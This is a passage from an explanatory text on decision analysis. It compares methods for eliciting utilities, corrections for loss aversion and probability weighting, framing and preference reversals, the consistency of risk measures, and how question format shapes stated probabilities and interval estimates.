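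Results from the other three methods show a larger problem. The table applies the corrections to the median answers about 13 years in state A, using death as the reference point in CE and in the two methods that compare lotteries. Its last column uses the parameters that Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted to their respondents' answers for this state and duration: λ = 2.13, γ = 0.93 for gains and 0.80 for losses, and a slightly curved value function for life-years.

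| Method | Expected utility | Tversky and Kahneman's parameters | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value equivalence (VE) | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Probability equivalence (PE) | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Certainty equivalence (CE) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Probability lottery equivalence (PLE) | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Value lottery equivalence (VLE) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The standard parameters reduce the difference between PE and CE but increase the difference between the two lottery methods. In PLE, Tversky and Kahneman's weights shrink the difference between the 35% chance in the question and the median answer of 16%, so the utility rises from 0.46 to 0.68. Bleichrodt and colleagues inferred that their respondents had overweighted probabilities between 10% and 20%, but by less than the standard parameters imply.

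They then fitted several models to each state and duration. Rank-dependent utility includes probability weighting but no loss aversion. Disappointment aversion gives more weight to outcomes that fall short of what the gamble seemed to be worth. Two models of a "gambling effect" give outcomes a different utility when a sure option is present. The five methods form ten pairs, which over three durations makes 30 comparisons for each health state. The table shows the number of comparisons that remained significantly different.

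| Model | State A, of 30 | State B, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, linear life-years | 23 | 21 |
| Expected utility, curved life-years | 26 | 19 |
| Rank-dependent utility | 26 | 14 |
| Disappointment aversion | 20 | 15 |
| Gambling effect, utility depends on the option | 20 | 14 |
| Gambling effect, utility depends on the comparison | 19 | 8 |
| Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's parameters | 19 | 14 |
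| Prospect theory, fitted parameters | 11 | 4 |

No theory removed every difference. Fitted prospect theory did best, but it also had the most freedom to fit the data. Bleichrodt and colleagues chose its four parameters separately for each duration to minimise the differences among five utilities. The fitted γ for gains in state A fell from 0.93 at 13 years to 0.73 at 38 years, although a person's way of weighting probabilities shouldn't depend on how many years are at stake. They also had to limit the search, because in some cases it would otherwise have made the methods agree by shrinking all the utilities almost to zero. A stronger test would estimate the parameters from one set of questions and use them to predict the answers to another. The test of the standard parameters was something like this, and 33 of the 60 differences remained significant.

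### Attention to the scale of the answer

None of these models explains the long durations that people named in VE questions, but Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that scale compatibility might. This idea, which goes back to Tversky, Sattath and Slovic's work on contingent weighting, is that people give extra attention to the dimension they answer in. People asked for a sum of money attend more to the $1,000 prize, which makes the lottery seem better and raises the certainty equivalent. If they are asked for a probability instead, they attend more to the contrast between a certain payment and an uncertain one, which favours the sure sum and raises the probability equivalent. Both effects would make PE answers look more cautious than CE answers.

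Scale compatibility's prediction can easily be reversed. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that a person answering a PE question about health could focus on the chance of full health or on the chance of death, and that the direction of the bias depends on which one they focus on. They left scale compatibility out of their models for this reason. Hershey and Schoemaker simulated a related idea, that probabilities and outcomes differ in salience, along with anchoring, regret, strategic misrepresentation and attachment to what one already has. Each could create some bias, but none alone could reproduce their results. Scale compatibility fits too many possible results to be a strong explanation of this one until someone measures where people direct their attention or predicts it in advance.

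### Options that are hard to compare

Shubatt and Yang also start from a mismatch between the option and the scale, but their model specifies how large the mismatch is and which way it pushes the answer. In their model, a person has ordinary preferences but only a noisy impression of which of two options is better. The impression is more reliable when the options differ more in value and less reliable when their features are more dissimilar. For lotteries, the ease of comparison depends on the ratio

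difference in expected utility / dissimilarity of the payoffs

The denominator is the area between the two lotteries' payoff distributions, with payoffs expressed as utilities. It equals the average gap between the two sets of outcomes when they are lined up from worst to best.

To a risk-neutral person, a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth $150 more than a sure $350. The payoffs differ by $350 half the time and by $650 the other half, an average gap of $500, so the ratio is $150/$500, or 0.3. A 97% chance of $1,000 is also worth $150 more than a sure $820, but the average gap is about $199, so the ratio is about 0.75. The second choice should therefore be easier, even though the difference in expected value is the same. The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good in every respect, so the person has nothing to trade off.

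Shubatt and Yang then apply this to a price list, where a person chooses between a lottery and each of a series of sure sums. The person knows that $600 is better than $500 but isn't sure where the lottery ranks among the sums. With perfect information the person would answer correctly, and with none every position on the list would be equally likely, so the average answer would be in the middle. With partial information, the average answer falls between the correct position and the middle of the list, and it is closer to the middle when the comparison is harder.

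The pull toward the middle raises low answers and lowers high ones, whether people are naming sums or chances. In a probability-equivalent (PE) question, they therefore overvalue low sums and undervalue high ones. The pull explains the errors that make certainty equivalents seem to show the usual probability weighting and probability equivalents seem to show its reverse.

Loss aversion and comparison difficulty therefore predict errors in the same direction when the sure sum is small and in opposite directions when it is large. Suppose a risk-neutral person is asked what chance of $27 would be as good as $1.50 for sure. The correct answer is 5.6%. With λ = 2.25, the reference shift raises it to about 11.7%, and comparison difficulty would also raise it. If the sure sum is $24, the correct answer is 88.9%. The reference shift raises it to about 94.7%, while comparison difficulty lowers it.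 Adding Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting doesn't remove the conflict. With their parameters, the PE formula still implies more caution than the CE formula at every probability from 3% to 97%.

The October 2026 version of Shubatt and Yang's paper reports an experiment with 302 people, recruited through an online survey platform and randomly assigned to value lotteries by certainty equivalents (CE) or probability equivalents (PE). Each person completed 12 price lists using the assigned method, with money at stake and prizes of $9, $18 and $27. The chances of winning ran from 3% to 97% in the CE group, and the sure sums ran from 3.3% to 96.7% of the prize in the PE group.

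The average certainty equivalents followed the familiar pattern, and the average probability equivalents reversed it. People who named probabilities were more risk-averse at the low end and more risk-seeking at the high end than people who named certainty equivalents. Loss aversion around a fixed sure sum predicts the first difference but not the second.

Participants also stated how uncertain they were about their valuations. As the model requires, their uncertainty rose as the questions moved away from the extremes, where one option nearly dominates the other. A similar reversal appeared when the same people completed 12 further lists about delayed payments. When they valued a future payment in today's money, they looked impatient over short delays and patient over long ones. When they named the delay that would make a larger payment as good as an immediate one, the pattern flipped. A theory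 about gambles and losses does not obviously apply to sure payments at different dates, so this result favours a more general cause.

Averages also need some caution here, for the reason Wilcox gives. Suppose everyone in the experiment followed expected utility without error, but half had r = 0.5 and half had r = 2. The average price of a 5% chance would be about 11% of the prize, and the average PE for a sum worth 5% of the prize would also be about 11%. At 95%, both averages would be about 94%. Differences between people would produce the complete reversal without any pull towards the centre. This would require an implausible number of risk-loving people, and Shubatt and Yang's estimates from direct choices point to mild risk aversion in the group as a whole. Still, some variation in attitudes must contribute to the curves. This problem affects medians much less, and in Shubatt and Yang's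 separate experiment on preference reversals, the effect of changing the scale remained in the medians.

The experiment also doesn't rule out every form of loss aversion. Sprenger, and later Feldman and Ferraro, explained disagreements between CE and PE with models in which the reference point is a lottery. Loss aversion also shifts answers most near 50%, where a pull towards 50% can have little effect. The median PE answers in the health experiment lay between 0.49 and 0.72, so loss aversion may explain most of the disagreement there, and comparison difficulty may explain most of it near the ends of the scale.

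### A method that avoids the weights

An analyst could avoid choosing a correction by asking questions in which the distortions cancel. Wakker and Deneffe proposed the tradeoff method for this purpose. It asks a person to compare one lottery with another, as McCord and de Neufville's method does, but the utilities it produces don't depend on how that person weights the probability.

The procedure goes as follows, with invented answers.

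1. Choose two reference sums, here $100 and $200, a starting sum of $300, and a probability to use throughout, such as 50%.
2. Offer a 50% chance of $300 and otherwise $200. Ask what sum, x, would make a 50% chance of x and otherwise $100 equally good. Suppose the person says $450.
3. Put that answer in place of the starting sum. Offer a 50% chance of $450 and otherwise $200, and ask for the sum that would make up for receiving $100 otherwise. Suppose the person says $630.
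4. Continue until the answers cover the range of interest.

Let w be the weight that the person gives to the 50% chance of the larger sum. The two answers imply

w · (u($450) − u($300)) = (1 − w) · (u($200) − u($100))

w · (u($630) − u($450)) = (1 − w) · (u($200) − u($100))

The right-hand sides are identical, so w cancels and the steps from $300 to $450 and from $450 to $630 are equal in utility. If u($300) = 0 and u($630) = 1, then u($450) = 0.5, so the analyst has found the midpoint without knowing w. Wakker and Deneffe note that an event such as the success of an operation can replace the stated probability, provided the person regards it as equally likely in every question.

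Wakker and Deneffe tried the tradeoff method on both money and length of life. People were more risk-averse about life than about money, but the tradeoff utilities had similar curvature for both. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra caution about life came from stronger departures from expected utility. An analyst who relied on CE or PE would have attributed that caution to the curvature of utility.

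The method usually takes more questions, and two lotteries are harder to compare than a lottery and a sure sum. It also chains answers, so the objection to chaining in *Lottery Equivalents* applies here too. The cancellation works only if the weight stays the same from one question to the next, and it does not stop answers from drifting towards the centre of a list.

Abdellaoui and colleagues checked the tradeoff utilities against judgements that involve no risk, in which people compared strengths of preference, such as whether having $10 rather than nothing matters more than having $110 rather than $100. Utilities from these judgements did not differ significantly from tradeoff utilities, or from those based on certainty equivalents with a one-third chance. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the utilities are equal, but the experiment could detect gaps of a realistic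 size, since it found one for the two-thirds lotteries under expected utility. The agreement between the tradeoff and strength-of-preference utilities may partly reflect the similarity of the two tasks, since in both, people judge whether one step up the scale is as large as another. None of the four measurements was a probability equivalent, so the experiment doesn't test the correction for loss aversion.

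### Correcting preferences in order to give advice

Decision analysts usually recommend the option with the highest expected utility because they regard expected utility as the right standard for choice. Wakker and Deneffe argue that prospect theory, which describes how people depart from that standard, is still useful to analysts because finding out a client's utilities is a descriptive task, even if the advice based on them is not. If the client weights probabilities when answering, an analyst who ignores this will record the wrong utilities and may recommend the wrong option. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker therefore proposed correcting the utilities when an analyst cannot hold interactive sessions to resolve a client's inconsistencies.

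The argument is strong for probability weighting, because few people, on reflection, would want a 90% chance of recovery to count as 71%. It is less clear for loss aversion, because a patient who has come to terms with state A might suffer more from losing it than a healthy person imagines. Dividing out λ would then remove part of what the patient cares about.

The health medians show that the correction can reverse medical advice. Suppose a person in state A expects to live 13 years, and a surgeon offers an operation with a 50% chance of restoring full health for those years and a 50% chance of immediate death. The uncorrected PE utility of 0.58 implies that the person should refuse, and the corrected 0.34 that they should accept. But the person has already said that they would want at least a 58% chance of full health. The corrected advice contradicts the plainest statement of preference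 the analyst has, and it relies on a value of λ that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from other people.

If the client is in the room, the analyst can show them the conflict and ask which answer they stand by. Wakker and Deneffe designed their method to allow such cross-checks because they believed an adviser should resolve inconsistencies rather than accept them. An analyst who has only a completed questionnaire must either correct the answers or implicitly assume that λ = 1 and that the client took every probability at face value. The experiments make that assumption hard to defend, but the standard parameters failed across five methods, so any single corrected number is also hard to defend. It is safer to calculate the recommendation under several plausible values. In the surgical example, with Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of probability weighting, the advice changes from accepting to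 refusing when λ falls below about 1.15.

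## Framing, preference reversals and agreement among risk measures

Measured risk preferences differ between certainty equivalents (CE) and probability equivalents (PE). They can also change when the analyst rewords the options, asks people to choose between bets instead of pricing them, or measures the same person with a different task.

### The same outcomes in different words

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same options in different words. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose A. Another 155 students read the same story,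 but with the programs described by how many people would die. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it has the same outcome as A.

Each student saw only one version, so no student gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Sampling error in groups of this size is only about 10 percentage points either way.

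Prospect theory can explain the pattern. If every life counts equally and probabilities are given the median weights that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated, a one-third chance of saving 600 people is worth about as much as saving 202 for certain, so B and A are almost tied. A two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is about as bad as 338 certain deaths, so D looks clearly better than C. Probability weighting alone can therefore explain the second group's choice. Explaining the first group's choice also requires a value curve that flattens, so that saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200.

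A simpler explanation is that some students filled in missing information. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. If the same reader took "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, they would have good reason to like A and dislike C.

This objection applies less to a study of lung cancer treatments, because its descriptions account for everyone. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some respondents saw how many of 100 people would be alive at each stage, and others saw how many would have died.

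| Stage | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18% of respondents chose radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. They suggest that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among patients. The physicians were imagining their own illness, so the study doesn't show how they would advise a patient.

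Framing also changes choices when money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman told three groups that one participant in ten would play for real money. In the first group, 78% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. The second group played a two-stage game, with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, which offered the same two options. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% took the $30. The third group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These were the same overall chances and prizes that the second group faced, but only 42% chose the $30.

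People may abandon such choices when they see the consequences. In another problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two decisions together. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether the person wins or loses. Of the students, 73% chose the worse combination and 3% chose the better one. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined gambles to 86 people, all 86 chose the better one.

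### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50 both pay about $4.47 on average. Most people choose the first bet, but give the second a higher value when they state what each is worth in money. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such preference reversals in 1971. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain them away in 1979, but found that they persisted with real payments.

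A preference reversal is harder to justify than a difference in caution. Suppose someone would pay $6 for the riskier bet and sell the safer one for $4, yet prefers the safer one in a direct choice. A trader could sell them the riskier bet for $6, swap it for the safer one and buy that back for $4, leaving them with neither bet and $2 less. As in Hershey and Schoemaker's chained test, no fixed utility function and probability weights can produce both answers unless the person made an error.

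Shubatt and Yang tested whether the reversal depends on pricing the bets in money. They used three safer bets, with a 90% to 98% chance of about $5, three riskier ones, with a 19% to 23% chance of about $20, and a version of each with prizes 1.6 times as large. Their 151 participants made 16 direct choices and valued all 12 bets, with money at stake. The researchers randomly assigned participants to value the bets by naming either a sure sum or a chance of winning $24 that they found as good as the bet.

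In direct choices, people clearly favored the safer bets. Those who valued the bets by naming sums of money gave the riskier ones higher values on average, which is the usual reversal. Those who named probabilities instead gave the safer bets higher values, so average valuations no longer contradicted choices. The medians followed nearly the same pattern. This counts against theories that attribute reversals to random error alone, because under those theories the median valuation should agree with the more common choice.

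Shubatt and Yang argue that hard comparisons pull answers toward the middle of the plausible range. This favors the riskier bet when people price the two bets in money, because the middle of its range is $11.75, compared with about $2.40 for the safer bet. It favors the safer bet when people price them as chances of winning $24, because that bet's range runs up to 94%. The middle is 47%, while a risk-neutral person should answer about 19%. The valuations in chances of winning may match people's choices only because the error favors the bet they prefer, so the match doesn't show that these valuations reveal the true preference.

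Participants' reports of how certain they were fit this account. By the researchers' measure, people who named sums were 56% less certain about the riskier bets than about the safer ones, while people who named chances were somewhat more certain about the riskier bets. A separate experiment with 152 people found the same pattern for guaranteed payments at different dates. Participants tended to choose a smaller payment soon over a larger one about two years later, but valued the later payment more highly in today's money. When others expressed their valuations as delays instead of sums, that reversal disappeared too.

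### Many measures of the same people

The experiments so far mostly compare averages. Someone who wants to know which of two clients is more cautious might not mind if one method makes everybody look bolder, as long as it keeps people in the same order. Correlations between measures test whether it does. A correlation of 1 between two tasks means that people's scores line up perfectly, and 0 means that a person's score on one task doesn't help predict their score on the other.

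In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave six tasks with real payments to 1,507 people aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. In one, participants pumped up a simulated balloon, earning a point per pump but losing the points if it burst. In another, they turned over cards, collecting gains until they stopped or hit a loss. The other four involved choices between gambles in different formats. Compared with someone who maximizes the average payoff, nobody was risk-seeking in the balloon task, but 79% were in the card task.

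The tasks also ranked people differently by risk aversion. Correlations between tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, and the highest was between two similar lists of lottery choices. Even for that pair, results on one list explained only about 12% of the variation on the other. Only 13% of participants were risk-averse in all six tasks, compared with 9% when the researchers shuffled each task's results among the participants.

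Pedroni and colleagues used prospect theory to estimate each participant's loss aversion, λ, in three tasks, and the estimates varied widely between tasks. The median was 1.36 and 1.64 in two lottery tasks but 0.43 in the card task, which would imply that the typical participant cared less about losses than gains. This is a problem for any analyst who wants to use a loss-aversion estimate from one method to correct answers from another.

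Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave four common tasks to 198 students in Innsbruck in a single session of about 40 minutes:

- Collecting boxes for €0.50 each, with a hidden bomb in one of 100 that wipes out the earnings.
- Choosing between a lottery and a series of sure sums.
- Choosing between two lotteries in each row of a list.
- Picking one of six lotteries.

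The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. But Holzmeister and Stefan warn that a correlation is a poor test of whether a person's preferences are stable. If half the students took 60 boxes and a fairly safe lottery, and the other half took 70 boxes and a slightly riskier lottery, the correlation would be perfect, even though every student would be risk-seeking in one task and risk-averse in the other.

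They therefore checked whether one power utility curve could explain a student's answers to both tasks in each pair. On average, it could do so for 2.8 of the six possible pairs, compared with 1.3 for simulated students who answered at random. The real students' results were much like those of simulated students whose answers to each task were drawn independently from the real answers to that task, as if a student's behavior in one task barely helped predict their behavior in another.

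### Questionnaires and repeated measurements

Psychologists often measure risk preference by asking people how willing they are to take risks, or how often they do risky things such as drinking or smoking. Renato Frey and colleagues, working in the same Swiss–German project as Pedroni, compared 39 measures, including self-reports and behavioral tasks. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, the average correlations were between 0.08 and 0.20 for measures of the same type and between 0.03 and 0.13 for measures of different types.

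Frey and colleagues nonetheless found a general risk factor, a statistical summary of what the measures have in common. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that it accounted for 61% of the variance their model explained. Because this is a share of explained variance, it does not mean that one trait explains most risky behavior. Holzmeister and Stefan note that the general factor explains much of the variation in questionnaires but less in experimental tasks. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on the factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores. A composite of many measures can therefore rank people quite consistently over time, even when the individual measures hardly agree.

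Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide much more data on repeated measurement in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combines 358 measures from 579,114 respondents. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It averaged 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks, 0.60 for questions about how often people engage in risky behavior, and only 0.25 for behavioral tasks.

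A reliable answer isn't necessarily a good measure of risk preference. The reliability of frequency questions ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking, but people may keep smoking because they are addicted, regardless of their risk preference. Self-reports and behavioral tasks can also support different conclusions about who takes risks. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better numeracy and working memory reported slightly more tolerance for risk. Behavioral tasks showed no such relationship on average, and the results varied widely across tasks.

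### Noisy tasks or constructed preferences

Low reliability offers an innocent explanation for low correlations. If random errors in two tasks are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

Even if two tasks measured exactly the same attitude, they would correlate at only 0.25 if each had a reliability of 0.25. Holzmeister and Stefan's correlations are about that size, so noise alone could explain why they are low.

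An analyst can correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the formula's square-root term. For Pedroni's lowest correlation, 0.06, this gives 0.24. For the highest, 0.34, it gives 1.36, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1, so those two lists must either be more reliable than the average task or share some of their errors. The economists Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv developed a related correction for experiments, which uses repeated measurements of the same attitude and requires their errors to be independent. If someone misunderstands a task in the same way twice, the correction treats the misunderstanding as part of their preference.

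Noise is a less convincing explanation for the gap between tasks and questionnaires. With reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.61, two measures of the same attitude should correlate at about 0.39. The highest average correlation between types of measure in Frey's data was 0.13, and correcting for unreliability raises it to only about 0.33. This calculation is rough because Bagaïni and colleagues' reliabilities come from other samples and many different tasks. Still, the true correlation must be well below 1 unless Frey's measures were much less reliable than theirs.

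Direct attempts to allow for error have had mixed value. Pedroni and colleagues report that correcting for error changed their results little. Holzmeister and Stefan simulated students whose underlying attitudes varied randomly from task to task, and the simulated students were more consistent than the real ones. But the simulation set the random variance equal to the variance between people, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.5. At a reliability of 0.25, the random variance would be three times the variance between people, so the simulation doesn't rule out noise of the size Bagaïni and colleagues found.

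Correcting a correlation for random error also does not account for differences in averages. Random error can shift an average, but it would have to be very large to explain why nobody is risk-seeking in one task and 79% are in another. It also does not readily explain why reversals run mainly in one direction, or why a change in wording shifts so many people's choices the same way.

Pedroni and colleagues favor the other explanation, that people construct their preferences during the task. Holzmeister and Stefan support it with different evidence that students knew when they were taking more risk. After each task, students rated how risky their decision was, and the average ratings closely tracked the differences in measured risk aversion. Numeracy and comprehension scores had almost no relationship to consistency. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that students who knowingly took different risks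 were not simply making mistakes.

That argument is weaker than it may seem, because the students could see their decision while rating it. Someone who had chosen a risky option by accident could still recognize it as risky. Whether people stand by their choices would be better evidence. Holzmeister and Stefan cite an experiment by Dulleck and colleagues (2015) in which only about 13% of participants wanted to change a decision when they had the chance. This suggests that many inconsistent choices are not accidental, though a person can be content with each decision on its own and still object to the combination, as the students who chose the worse pair of gambles might have done.

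Low reliability doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because a person with no settled preference may also construct a different one each time. Both explanations could be true, with noise causing much of the disagreement between individual scores and the task determining their average.

### Using a single risk-aversion number

If noise is the main problem, the remedy is to take more measurements. A task with a reliability of 0.25 would need about 12 repetitions with independent errors for their average to reach a reliability of 0.8. Repetitions in one sitting probably share some errors, so it would be better to spread them over several days or use a mixture of tasks. The average could then be reliable enough to identify the more cautious of two clients.

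An adviser calculating which investment to recommend needs to know exactly how cautious the client is, and ranking clients by caution doesn't show that. Averaging a client's results over several tasks doesn't settle it either, because the average depends on which tasks are included. Pedroni and colleagues point out that financial institutions often just ask clients what level of risk they prefer. The answer may be fairly stable, but "quite willing to take risks" can't be converted into the smallest sure sum a client would accept in place of a gamble.

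If people construct their preferences when asked, there may be no general number for an adviser to find, even with more measurements. It would make more sense to ask about options with sums and probabilities similar to those in the actual decision, and to describe them in more than one way. If the client's answers conflict, resolving the conflict together may produce a considered answer for that decision, but it may not apply to other decisions.

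The size of the resulting error depends on how far the analyst extrapolates. For the power curve u(x) = x^r, Holzmeister and Stefan's average estimates of r ranged from 0.162 with certainty equivalents to 0.613 when students picked one of six lotteries. For an even chance of €15 or €5, sums within the range the students saw, these values imply certainty equivalents of about €8.90 and €9.50. For an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, they imply about $14 and $320.

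## Experiments on how question format changes stated probabilities

How a question is asked also changes the probabilities people state, even when no gamble or payment is involved. When experimenters know the true answers, they can test both whether the formats disagree and which is more accurate.

### Fixing the value or the probability

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* tested both ways of asking about a quantity such as the technician's repair time. In the fixed-probability version, participants compared the unknown quantity with a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size represents a probability. If the sector covers 25% of the disc, the technician looks for a number of hours such that the repair seems as likely to take less time than that as the wheel is to stop on the colour. In the fixed-value version, the number of hours is given, and the technician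 looks for the probability that the repair will take less time than that.

The fixed-value format was slightly but consistently better. Its estimates were more accurate and more precise, and its answers were more often monotonic, meaning that a participant didn't give "less than eight hours" a lower probability than "less than six hours". It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it. These are reasons to choose fixed values when the two formats are otherwise equally suitable, but an analyst can't work out from a slight advantage in accuracy how to correct answers from the other format.

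### Producing an interval or judging one

The difference is much larger for intervals. An analyst can ask the technician to produce an interval, as in "Between which two numbers of hours are you 90% sure the repair time will fall?" Or the analyst can supply the interval and ask for its probability, as in "What is the chance that the repair takes between four and nine hours?" Someone who answers the first question with four and nine should answer the second with 90%.

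People's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. An analyst who takes these intervals at face value will therefore see the true value fall outside them about five times as often as expected. If people's errors follow a bell curve, their intervals are about 41% as wide as they should be.

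McKenzie and colleagues found that experts were about as overconfident as novices when they gave 90% intervals. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the IT industry and the university, so they could compare expert and novice answers on each topic. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowered it by about as much. The experts' intervals are still more useful to an analyst because they are narrower and closer to the truth.

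One partial remedy is to ask for each end of the interval separately. The psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people for a number that the true value had a 90% chance of being above, and then for a number that it had a 90% chance of being below. The two answers form an 80% interval. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay that Mandelkern co-wrote, describes an experiment in which 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave them in one step and 57% when they gave each end separately. Assuming a bell curve, the one-step intervals were about 40% as wide as they should have been, and the two-step intervals about 62%.

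Asking people to judge intervals works even better. Winman, Hansson and Juslin found in *Subjective probability intervals* (2004) that the overconfidence in intervals people produced almost disappeared when people instead estimated the probability that those same intervals contained the true value. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson had described this kind of disagreement between question formats in 1999 and called it format dependence. Depending on which question they ask, researchers can conclude that people are badly overconfident or nearly calibrated about the same quantities.

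In an experiment described in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Teigen and Jørgensen asked participants for intervals at a stated level of confidence, such as 90%. When later asked how often those intervals would contain the true value, the participants gave much lower figures, such as 50%.

Winman and colleagues tentatively explain the gap with a "naive sampling model", in which people treat the few cases that come to mind as if they represented all cases. Suppose the technician remembers three similar repairs, which took four, six and nine hours, and offers four to nine hours as nearly the whole range. On average, the range of n randomly chosen cases covers (n − 1)/(n + 1) of all cases, which is only half when n is three, so ranges produced this way tend to be too narrow. If the analyst instead names an interval in advance and the technician answers with the share of the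 same three repairs that fall inside it, the answer is a rough estimate but is right on average.

Mandelkern's essay offers a more charitable explanation. In everyday conversation, a narrow range is usually more helpful than a wide one, so people asked for a 90% interval may give one narrower than the range they would call 90% likely. Teigen and Jørgensen's result fits this explanation well, since their participants seemed to know that the intervals would often miss the true value. Either way, an analyst who treats these intervals as 90% likely to contain the true value will underestimate the chance of an extreme outcome.

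Haran developed a method in which the analyst divides the entire range of possible values into bins, the person gives a probability for each bin, and the analyst calculates an interval from the answers. These intervals contain the true value more often than ordinary 90% intervals do, sometimes often enough to eliminate overconfidence. Part of the improvement may come from the range the bins cover. Someone with no idea of the answer who spreads 100% equally over ten bins will have a 90% interval that covers nine of them, and it will rarely miss the true value. If the bins covered a narrower range, the same probabilities would produce a narrower interval.

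Changing the order of the questions seems to have less effect. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, people gave a best guess either before or after the other three steps of a four-step question about an interval. The order had no significant effect on the guesses in eight of nine tests, or on the calibration of the intervals. In a reply printed in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron says the research he knows suggests that no mathematical correction will work consistently, though some psychological techniques might help a lot. The hit rates above support his view, because widening everybody's intervals by a factor that fixes one-step intervals would make intervals built from separate ends too wide.

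### Equal shares of the listed categories

Partition dependence is the tendency of people's stated probabilities to move towards an equal split across whatever categories the question lists. Someone who knows nothing about three possible outcomes might reasonably give each 33%. If the analyst splits one of them into three, making five categories, the same reasoning gives each 20%, although the person has learned nothing.

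Splitting a category can greatly increase the total probability an expert gives it. Suppose a question about the cost of an accident offers three categories: under $1 million, $1 million to $1 billion, and over $1 billion. An expert who divides the probability equally among them gives the highest category 33%. If the analyst splits that category into $1–10 billion, $10–100 billion, and over $100 billion, the same expert gives each of the five categories 20%, and the probability of a cost over $1 billion rises to 60%.

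Most experts know something, so a more realistic model mixes the evidence with the equal shares:

stated probability = λ · (equal share) + (1 − λ) · (probability based on the evidence)

Here λ is the weight on equal shares, not loss aversion. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the evidence supports a 10% chance that the cost exceeds $1 billion. If one of three categories covers costs over $1 billion, the expert says 0.4 × 33% + 0.6 × 10%, or about 19%. If three of five categories cover the same range, their total is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, or 30%, which is three times the figure the evidence supports.

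Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that wording alone can suggest a partition, or a way of dividing up the possibilities, even when the event is the same. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, and so a starting point of 50%, while "Will the hottest day of next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, and a starting point of about 14%. Ding and Feldman repeated several of these experiments in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, randomly assigning 603 Americans recruited online to one wording or the other. Their groups were much larger than those in the original study.

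| Question | Equal share of the longer list | Median, wording that suggests two possibilities | Median, wording that suggests the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day of seven | 14% | 23.75% | 15% |
| Sports, one outcome of seven | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Business, one outcome of thirty | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Weather, an event covering five days of seven | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| Job offer, one candidate of ten | 10% | 70% | 50% |

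The list wording lowered the other answers but raised the answer to the fourth question, as expected if people assign equal shares of probability to the options. If mentioning a longer list merely made people think of an event as unlikely, the list wording would have lowered this answer too.

The effects were mostly smaller than in 2003, and Ding and Feldman found no reliable difference for the business question or for a choice between a sure payment and a bet. About 21% took the bet under one wording and 24% under the other, compared with 23% and 11% in the original experiment. The wording also did not determine most people's answers. Among those who read the two-way wording of the first weather question, 19% answered within five points of 50%, while 34% answered within five points of one in seven.

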